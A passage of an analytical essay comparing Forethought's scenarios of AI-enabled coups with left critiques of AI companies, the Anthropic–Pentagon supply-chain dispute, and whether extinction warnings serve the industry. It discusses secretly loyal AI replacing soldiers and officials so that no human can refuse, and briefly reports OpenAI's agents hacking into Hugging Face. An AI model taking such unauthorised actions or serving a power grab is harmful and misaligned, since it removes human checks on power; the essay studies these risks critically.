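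The number may also be too high even for the broad category. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The study is better evidence that experts take concentrated power seriously than of how likely any particular disaster is. Because its forecast stops in 2030, it also provides little evidence about permanence.

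### What could keep power spread out?

One objection is that rivals will prevent any company or country from getting too far ahead. The short lead of closed models over open-weight ones is some evidence for this, and Hadshar accepts that competitors might keep up, especially if using AI to improve AI speeds progress only a little. But even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI sped up research.

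Forethought's main reply is that a coup remains possible even with several equally good AI companies. A head of state can use AI against citizens at home without having better AI than a foreign rival, just as Chile's generals didn't need to be stronger than Argentina's to seize power. Rivals therefore protect better against one world ruler than against several national dictators, who could together rule billions of people.

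Sceptics also expect governments and armies to adopt AI slowly, or AI to be less capable than the scenarios assume. Armies test equipment for years and will be cautious about machines that decide whom to shoot. The cooperation example partly supports this objection. If AI halves the number of people a plan needs, from 1,000 to 500, the chance that it goes unopposed rises only from 0.004% to about 0.7%. In that example, automation greatly helps plotters only when it has replaced nearly everybody.

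Slow adoption of AI may not prevent a takeover, because a leader can choose which jobs to automate first. Replacing the lawyers, auditors and officers who are most likely to object could matter more than replacing thousands of clerks, and a few automated battalions might be enough to take a capital. A war, or the fear of one, could also persuade a cautious army to automate faster. Slow adoption does give the public more time to notice a takeover, which would matter most if an elected leader were seizing power gradually.

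The most hopeful objection is that institutions will adapt. Voters, courts, journalists and most powerful people would lose out if a tiny group took over, so they have good reasons to resist. Successful coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and elected leaders rarely turn such democracies into dictatorships. But past coups all needed human supporters, and the argument about AI is that it could remove that need. Elections every few years may also be too slow to restrain a fast-moving government, and a leader who wants power may abolish the safeguards first.

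Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to a very low level if work on them starts early enough. A plotter would also have to trust the AI to obey, and one who doubted it would might prefer human accomplices, who can refuse.

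## Does this analysis say more about catastrophe than other critical work on AI?

Critical scholars warned about the power of AI companies years before Forethought described AI-enabled coups. Whether they were warning about a catastrophe depends on the four tests: how many people the danger would affect, whether anyone could still check those in power, whether their rule would last, and why attempts to end it would fail.

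### What do the political economists fear most?

*Artificial Power* (June 2025), by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, describes an America that technology billionaires have largely captured. In its account, they buy newspapers and elections, and their companies push AI into government agencies that are cutting services to save money. The companies are also becoming too big to fail. AI Now points out that seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a collapse in AI would hurt ordinary savers too. If governments respond by subsidising data centres, the public could be paying for them for years.

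This would be hard to undo, but AI Now doesn't think it would be permanent. It calls the companies' power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", partly because they lose money on every user and their models fail at basic tasks. The second point is weaker now that agents can finish a skilled programmer's day of work. AI Now's better evidence is that American courts had ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, which shows that courts can still check a company that powerful.

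The AI Now Institute also has a political reason for stressing hope. *A Roadmap for Action*, the last chapter of its report *Artificial Power*, objects to predictions of both doom and utopia because they turn the public into passive witnesses. People who believe they have already lost rarely organise. That gives AI Now a reason to say that the companies can be beaten, but it isn't evidence that they can.

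The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) is about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Colville (2026) sets out its argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Since mid-2026 all the major AI companies have released personal agents to the public. Each company wants its agent to be the one place where people shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with the government. If one or a few companies succeed, they could charge sellers huge commissions, set each customer's price from personal data and choose which news people see.

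Colville also warns of coercion. A company whose agents handled most of a country's benefit claims, for example, could threaten to suspend the service while parliament debated a law it opposed. A state with influence over the company could use the same threat against its opponents. Such coercion would come much closer to unchecked power than a large market share does, and it could affect most people who use digital services. But the danger depends on people being unable to switch agents, and Colville accepts that competition would reduce it. The institute's proposals assume that governments can still prevent it.

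According to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026), the French competition authority found in July that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already controlled more than 84% of the agent sector. Colville expects the owners of existing platforms to dominate because they can build agents into products that people already use, and counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic became market leaders without owning a phone system or an email service that people depended on. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could replace the leading platform companies without changing the structure of the platform economy, in which case users who can't leave would gain little from the change of owner.

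In *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, Hart-Landsberg (2026) names the people he considers responsible, including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who worked together at PayPal. He argues that Silicon Valley's billionaires have used their wealth, control of technology and allies in government to secure tax cuts, subsidies for chip makers, more fossil fuel production and a larger AI-driven military. Sacks's investment fund backed Palantir, SpaceX and xAI, and AI Now lists him as President Trump's "AI czar", so he could influence policy towards an industry in which his fund had invested.

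Hart-Landsberg says the oligarchs would happily "destroy our lives in pursuit of mega-profits and a fantasy future". But he also expects the damage to produce the resistance that stops them, as higher energy bills and worse jobs turn people against AI. In a companion article of August 2026, he argues that today's systems cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across most tasks, and that agents will not cause mass unemployment. These views fit his expectation of resistance, since workers can always fight back if companies will always need them.

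Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer whose own works AI companies used to train models, does claim in *Extinction-level capitalism* that the damage could be permanent. He argues that AI that works as intended will gradually corrode liberal democracy and could cause an "irreversible shift" to another political system. AI only has to amplify the existing concentration of capital for this to happen, even if no one acts maliciously. Political economists can therefore argue that the damage could be permanent without abandoning their method. Butterick can make this argument more easily than Hart-Landsberg because he assumes that AI will succeed.

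### What do other critics of AI fear?

Critics of bias and discrimination have some of the best evidence of harm. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of child-care benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many families fell into debt. Journalists and members of parliament were able to hold the government to account by exposing the scandal, and it resigned in January 2021, but this came far too late for the families.

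Dan McQuillan makes the most radical version of this critique in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that AI lets institutions decide who gets support and "sanctions the operations that allow death". He also thinks reformers can't turn existing AI systems to good ends, because these systems have a momentum of their own. That is close to claiming that AI's course is irreversible, but he devotes the end of the book to how people can resist, so he evidently thinks they can still change it.

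Environmental critics have the strongest case that the harms they describe are irreversible, since an extinct species doesn't come back and carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker 2025), a study for the German Informatics Society, describes harm that spreads as AI becomes part of farming, oil production and other industries. For example, if AI makes oil cheaper to extract, people may burn more of it. The study lists concentrated power as one of the underlying causes, along with weak regulation, market pressure and secrecy.

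Schön and colleagues call the effects "potentially irreversible" as part of their definition of systemic environmental risk, but they did not measure whether the effects are irreversible. They reviewed published work, interviewed six experts and acknowledge that the size of these risks is uncertain. The direct effects are easier to measure. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, but the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Climate change could be a catastrophe by any of the usual standards, but AI is so far a small contributor to it.

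Critics of military AI write about the most immediate violence. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, blames the American military's excessive reliance on AI targeting in Iran for the bombing of an elementary school, which killed more than 100 children. He also cites Israeli officers who said they felt morally absolved when they killed civilians because the machine had chosen the target. Forethought, writing about coups, worries that AI will replace soldiers who might refuse an order, but these officers kept their jobs and became less inclined to refuse.

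In 2012, Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity*, a report against fully autonomous weapons, that emotionless robots would let a dictator attack his own people without fearing that the troops would turn on him. This is the central argument about AI-enabled coups, and it appeared thirteen years before Forethought's report on them.

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the beliefs of people who want to build AGI. The acronym stands for seven ideologies, which The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas these ideologies share to twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the pursuit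 of AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power, and that nobody can properly test a system whose purpose has no limits.

Critiques of the TESCREAL bundle suggest a motive, which studies of ownership lack. Somebody who thinks that trillions of future people depend on the right group controlling AI might see a few decades of unelected rule as a minor harm by comparison. But the bundle includes people who disagree about AGI. Hart-Landsberg describes effective altruists as fearing that it could annihilate or enslave humanity, and effective accelerationists as wanting to build it as fast as possible. Some of the best work on extreme concentrations of power also comes from inside the bundle. William MacAskill, whom The Nation names as a leading advocate of longtermism, co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The history of a person's ideas can explain why they might want power,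 but it can't show that they will seek it.

| Work | Worst outcome | Scale | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Billionaires capture the economy and the state | Mostly the United States, with effects abroad | No, because organised people can end it |
| Colville, for Open Markets | A few companies control the agents that people need for daily life | Potentially most users of digital services | No, if governments act in time |
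| Hart-Landsberg | Oligarchs run the state for profit and damage the climate | The United States, plus the climate | No, because resistance is growing |
| Butterick | AI ends liberal democracy | Liberal democracies | Yes, as a risk |
| Bias: *Resisting AI* | Institutions use AI to decide whom to help and whom to let die | Mainly people whom institutions already treat badly | Beyond reform, but open to resistance |
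| Environment: Schön and colleagues | Lasting damage to climate, water and wildlife | The whole planet | Potentially |
| Military AI: Grossman | Machines choose targets and nobody feels responsible | More than 100 children in one strike | The deaths are |
| Ideology: Gebru and Torres | Believers in AGI centralise power and harm marginalised groups | Potentially everyone | They attribute the ambition to shape the far future to AGI's advocates |

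### Which critics come closest to the danger?

If catastrophe simply means enormous and lasting harm, the environmental critics say the most about it. They study harm on a planetary scale, and physics explains why attempts to correct it would fail. None of the political economists has an equally firm reason to think that the harms they describe couldn't be corrected.

Schön and colleagues rank lower if the question is about catastrophic power concentration, because in their account concentrated power helps cause the disaster but isn't the disaster. Either could happen without the other, since a perfectly democratic world could still wreck its climate and a dictatorship could run on solar power.

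Critical work on military AI is a stronger rival to political economy here, because it deals with the moment on which a coup depends, when somebody has to decide whether to fire. Political economists write much less about that moment. But most critics of military AI ask who dies and who is responsible, and few ask who governs afterwards. That question matters because an army of obedient machines threatens foreigners more than the constitution if it is under a working parliament.

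Which critical work is most informative about catastrophe therefore depends on the route. Military work is more informative about coups, and political economy is more informative about how companies and their allies could gain control without one. The strongest part of the coup accounts is also their case for an abrupt loss of checks inside one country, so it is too strong to call political economy the critical work most directly about catastrophe. It is the most direct work on the slower route, and it is more direct than studies of bias on both routes.

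### What does political economy add to the coup accounts?

Forethought's scenarios begin with AI that surpasses the best human experts, while AI Now begins with contracts, subsidies and appointments that a journalist can investigate today. AI Now's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration created in 2025. AI Now accuses DOGE of using AI to justify breaking apart the federal government and raiding citizens' data in the name of efficiency. This matters for coups even if the AI works badly, because officials who have lost their jobs can't refuse unlawful orders.

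Political economists also question the assumption that somebody must seize the state. In AI Now's account, companies and the government absorb each other's interests. If the same small group already directs both, it has no need to overthrow the government, so soldiers would never receive an order to storm parliament and no single day would mark the end of democracy. Hadshar describes a similar scenario without a coup, but AI Now gives real examples of the intermediate steps.

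Feminist and other critical writers add a third point, that some people already have no checks on the power used against them. AI Now says that powerful institutions often use AI on people who can't opt out or appeal against a mistake, and gives immigration enforcement as the clearest case. A migrant whom a faulty system wrongly marks for deportation already lacks these checks. This can last for decades, and a researcher who watches only for a national coup would miss it. Southern US states, for example, kept most Black citizens from voting from about 1900 until 1965, while the country called itself a democracy.

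But the Southern system ended partly because people outside it still had votes, courts and a free press. Somebody who worries about coups can therefore reply that losing the last working checks would be worse than losing some of them. The two views are compatible, because we can learn what unchecked rule is like from how people without power are treated, and whether that rule will end depends partly on how many people still have power.

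### What does political economy leave out?

These texts give no threshold at which concentrated power becomes catastrophic. If oligarchs have already captured America, as AI Now says, it is hard to know what evidence would show that things were about to get much worse. A useful threshold would be observable, such as a government ignoring a final court ruling, or an army needing only a few hundred people to operate against citizens.

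They also don't explain how concentrated power could become permanent. AI Now comes closest when it mentions the companies "in whose hands power would be further concentrated if AGI ever were achieved", but it then turns to how talk of AGI attracts investment. AI Now thinks AGI is mostly a myth, and cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that simply scaling up current methods would produce it. But the argument about coups only requires machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials, not AGI in any grand sense. Companies are also not limited to scaling up current methods.

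Scholars who don't discuss loyal AI that could replace officials can defend that choice. Predictions about AI have often failed, and AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the American government spent a billion dollars with little result. Researchers can check claims about what exists, but not scenarios. This is a good reason to treat scenarios as conditional, but not to omit them, because a critic can say what would follow if loyal AI replaced officials without predicting that it will.

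### Could hidden workers still refuse?

Feminists have a possible answer to the claim that AI could make a concentration of power permanent. If AI hides human work instead of removing it, rulers will always depend on people who could stop working. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* (2026) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who sees AGI as capital's old dream of "a world without workers". Workers demand decent pay and can halt production if they don't get it. If the feminists are right about hidden labour, AI can't create such a world.

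People can depend on workers without needing their consent. Slaveholders in the American South depended on nearly four million enslaved people in 1860, and could usually force them to work. Whether workers can use their importance as leverage depends on what happens when they stop working, and how soon.

| Workers | If they all stopped | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Later models would be worse | Months |
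| Data-centre technicians | Services would fail as equipment broke down | Days or weeks |
| Power-station workers | Data centres would go dark when backup power ran out | Hours or days |
| People who care for children and the sick | Many other workers would have to stay at home | The same day |
| Soldiers and police officers | Nobody would carry out the order | Immediately |

The people feminist writers have done most to make visible are at opposite ends of this table. Annotators have little leverage, partly because they rarely know what their work is for. Suppose a plot needs ten people to give orders, and its AI learned from the labels of 10,000 annotators. The annotators can't oppose a plot they have never heard of, so only the ten could refuse. If each person who knows about the plot has an independent 1% chance of refusing, adding 50 technicians who know about it and could switch the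 system off would cut the chance that nobody refuses from 90% to 55%.

Carers have far more power, at least when they act together. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women stopped both paid work and housework for a day. Schools and factories closed, and fathers took their children to work. Parliament passed an equality law the next year. The strike is strong evidence that hidden work gives people power, but the women lived in one small country, knew about the strike and had a government that was not willing to shoot them.

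Employers can also weaken workers with AI that doesn't yet do their jobs. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, Hayes (2026) interviews the sociologist Alex Hanna, who says that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". A copywriter who believes a chatbot could replace her may accept lower pay even if the chatbot writes badly. Hidden labour doesn't guarantee workers bargaining power while people believe AI can work without them.

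The argument works better against permanent rule than against a coup. A coup may need only a few days of obedience, but a regime that hopes to last a century needs new chips, repairs and trained engineers throughout. If its essential workers had a 1% chance each year of bringing it down, it would have a 37% chance of surviving for 100 years. Even weak leverage is therefore a serious threat to permanent rule, unless the regime automates the essential jobs. It might do so, since automation has already reduced some kinds of data work.

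### What if the state turns on a company?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a difficult case for anyone who locates power mainly in corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

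On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that a California federal court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

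Hart-Landsberg counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the prominent members of a billionaire community whose agenda Trump largely shares. Anthropic's case shows that this alliance doesn't protect every member. AI Now's framework explains this better, because AI Now had already noted in 2025 that the administration used antitrust mostly as a political weapon against companies it saw as adversaries. A government that rewards friendly companies and punishes unfriendly ones may be more dangerous than one that companies control, because it makes companies compete to obey it.

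The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Elected governments are supposed to decide how armies use lawful weapons, and voters never gave Anthropic a veto. Verdegem and AI Now object to private companies making public decisions, and here a public official took such a decision back from a company. Whether that protects democracy depends on what the official wants to do. Critics who care only about taking power from companies cannot distinguish a government that overrules a company to enforce the law from one that does so to escape a limit on its own power.

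Competition among AI companies protects customers, and anti-monopoly writers usually welcome it, but it also makes it easier for a government to get around a company's refusal. Suppose each company would independently refuse a dangerous request half the time. With one possible supplier, a government is refused 50% of the time. With five, all of them refuse only about 3% of the time. If the government punishes one company for refusing, and this lowers the other four companies' chance of refusing to 20% each, all five refuse only about eight times in 10,000.

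Anthropic still has other customers and can still go to court, so its situation falls well short of unchecked power. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 that court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

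## Do warnings about extinction serve the companies that make them?

Anthropic has refused some government demands, but it has also asked governments for rules on AI. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the UN Security Council to back international standards for AI, as Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports. Both say that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many critics of the industry think companies profit from warning that their products might kill people.

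### The case against the warnings

Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over one of her papers, said in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) that executives are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable those systems are. A bank that hears a chatbot might outwit humanity may not check whether it can do routine work such as reading invoices. Later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. People who accept this warning have a reason to give more money and power to whoever makes it.

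The warnings may also distract people. The journalist Paris Marx told Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, that science fiction and delusion draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

Gebru's most serious charge is regulatory capture, an industry's success in shaping the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, citing American limits on the weight of trucks, which suited the railroads. Safety rules could protect a large AI company in the same way. A rule that costs every developer $100 million a year would cost a company with 100 million users $1 per user, and one with 10 million users $10 per user. Gebru, however, thinks companies want "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Both outcomes are capture, but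 a company that wants to burden its rivals will ask for strict rules, while one that wants to police itself will resist them.

In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (Ringer, 2026), the computer scientist Talia Ringer accuses companies of shifting responsibility onto their tools, an argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the company Hugging Face in July, for instance, talk of what the agents wanted drew attention away from the people who had built and tested them. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, similarly complains that chief executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent, though warning about the danger doesn't relieve their companies of responsibility for it.

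Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. For example, someone who warns that Facebook's advertisements can make anyone vote for anyone is repeating what Facebook would like advertisers to believe. The LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, similarly criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for repeating Silicon Valley's claim that an AI revolution is near, even though he is a critic of Silicon Valley. The network thinks the real danger is a financial bubble.

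Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups could also be called criti-hype, because it assumes very capable AI. But it names the heads of AI companies as the people most likely to build secretly loyal systems, which does little to promote those companies.

### Two letters and two tiers

Two letters from the AI industry in July 2026 seem to contradict each other. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", arguing that open-weight models spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few providers from controlling it. Four days later, in *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support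 an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the letters fit together because they concern different levels of the industry. At the lower level, businesses and public bodies would build customisable models into everything they do. At the upper level, a few companies would keep the most powerful systems, and governments would rely on those companies to define the dangers and help write the rules. Neither letter would change who owns the infrastructure.

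| Company | *Open Weights* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed it; Amodei signed |
| OpenAI | Joined after publication | Endorsed it; its chief scientist signed |
| Google | Joined after publication | About 200 employees signed |
| Meta | Among the first 25 | Its chief scientist signed |

OpenAI's conduct is Scott's best evidence, because a company that backs both letters would do well on both tiers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google joined the first letter although they sell mostly closed models. Nvidia also has an obvious interest, because people who run their own models need chips.

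Scott's upper tier is less secure than it looks, because by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. If the American leaders slowed down alone, followers such as Moonshot would soon catch up. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if the followers had to slow down too, which an international agreement might ensure.

Such an agreement would partly resemble a cartel. Suppose two rivals each spend $10 billion a year on new models because neither dares to fall behind. If both agreed to spend $5 billion, each would save $5 billion and keep its place. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that companies could be talking about slowing down more because of their heavy spending than because of safety. Even a signatory from OpenAI, Geoff Penington, acknowledged that a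 coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, as the blogger thezvi records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But someone who sincerely feared AI would want the same agreement, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't, so we can't infer the motive from the proposal itself.

### Do companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

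The evidence mostly shows companies resisting rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that would have spared small developers most of the burden. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it cautious support after securing amendments, and the governor vetoed it. Gebru's account, in which companies want to police themselves, fits this opposition better than the idea that they want rules only they can afford.

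Anthropic's position on open models is the best evidence for the second idea. Willison (2026) quotes the company's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation lets competitors avoid much of the cost of building a model, so a crackdown would help Anthropic directly. But Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open weights, and the reasons it gave, including the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, could be sincere.

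In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down their products' dangers, which counts against the idea that warnings are good for business. Critics can reply that AI is different, because warning about its dangers can make it sound clever, while warning that cigarettes kill does nothing similar for cigarettes. The companies also have ways to gain influence that don't depend on fear of extinction. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political fund supporting President Trump.

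Swoboda and colleagues also find no evidence that talk of extinction attracts investment. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. The critics' accounts of the financial motive are also hard to test. Gebru told Duran that companies had used the rhetoric to prepare for stock market listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Both claims may be true, but a theory that explains both listing and not listing doesn't predict which a company will do.

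### What does it cost an insider to warn?

Some people who warn about AI have done so at financial risk to themselves, which suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

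Employees give up much less by signing a letter that their employer endorses. The researcher Andrew Trask counted signatures to *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operations. Signing was probably easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. A copy of the list made the same day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared for their careers, but people also hide their names for privacy.

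Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he had a company or even a job in technology, so he can't have invented the fear to sell Claude. But a sincere belief can still be convenient for a company. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. People who think AI will soon be enormously powerful are also more likely to take jobs building it, so the companies' staff would be more alarmed than other people even if nobody lied.

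Coxon's sacrifice is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, but only weak evidence that he was right. It also counts against the claim that all such warnings are a sales technique. Nor do companies always want their employees to warn people. Swoboda and colleagues cite whistleblowers who complained to American regulators in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements with staff discouraged them from reporting safety problems.

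### Do extinction stories make people forget present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

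Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter.

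| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction-type harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

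"Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the result, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction a few would probably have looked true by luck.

The only result in the table that supports the critics is a fall of 0.42 in the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter slightly less. After correction, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The effect disappeared in the larger June experiment. People there also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

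The study is good evidence that reading a few alarming articles doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't show that extinction talk never distracts anyone, because participants could give every danger a high score, while a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention. Nobody has settled whether extinction talk crowds out other subjects in these settings.

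Some evidence suggests that institutions can attend to both present harms and catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and other present harms in the same year that he vetoed the bill on catastrophes. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports that prosecutors from 47 American states announced in August 2026 that Meta would pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over accusations that it had designed addictive products it knew would harm children. That case concerned social media, though, so it did not have to compete with catastrophic risks for the attention of AI committees. A better test would be to compare the hearings, staff and research money that governments devoted to each subject before and after a wave of warnings.

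*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health raised more concern than extinction. A company that wanted to keep people calm about its present conduct might therefore prefer them to discuss extinction. This is the best remaining version of the distraction argument, but it holds only if people would otherwise have mobilised against present harms.

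### Who checks the companies under the White House Accord?

At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives and President Trump signed a set of safety commitments that the government calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Goodman, the executives who appeared with Trump included Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking them is not in itself illegal.

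Voluntary commitments also need somebody to check that the companies keep them. If a company hires its own auditor, it can replace one that is too strict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors chosen and paid by factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more accurately and the factories polluted less. Journalists and governments watch AI companies more closely than most factories, but an auditor hired by an AI company would have the same incentive to report favorably.

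The Accord's commitments are voluntary, which supports Gebru's claim that the companies are getting self-regulation. The Accord is poor evidence that they are using safety rules to shut out rivals, because a startup that didn't sign doesn't have to comply with it. That could change if the government made the commitments a condition of its contracts.

It is also unclear whether warnings about extinction produced the Accord. Meta and Nvidia were among the first signatories of *Open Weights*, which called for safety rules tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they got the same lenient terms as Anthropic. A government that wants to beat China might have offered those terms without the warnings. The test of the Accord is whether outsiders can check the companies. If an independent auditor publishes a damaging finding and the company has to change something, Gebru's description will look too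 harsh.

### Replies from the left

Some of the best answers to the critics come from people who share their dislike of the industry. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Phillips (2026) accepts that Silicon Valley has sold nonsense before, including cryptocurrency and the metaverse. People have also predicted catastrophes that never came, such as the collapse of computer systems in the year 2000. But past false alarms don't show that a new warning is false. Phillips argues that the plausibility of criti-hype "should not substitute for examining evidence".

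Phillips points out that many people who want precautions have no stake in the AI companies, including academics, whistleblowers and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey has warned about danger to the banking system, not extinction, but Phillips's argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely, only on the dangers being greater than the critics admit.

As more direct evidence of independent opinion, Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Whittaker could answer that academics also depend on companies for computing power and future jobs. That is a fair reason to discount the survey somewhat, but Whittaker's theory doesn't explain why dependence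 would make researchers more afraid of the companies' products.

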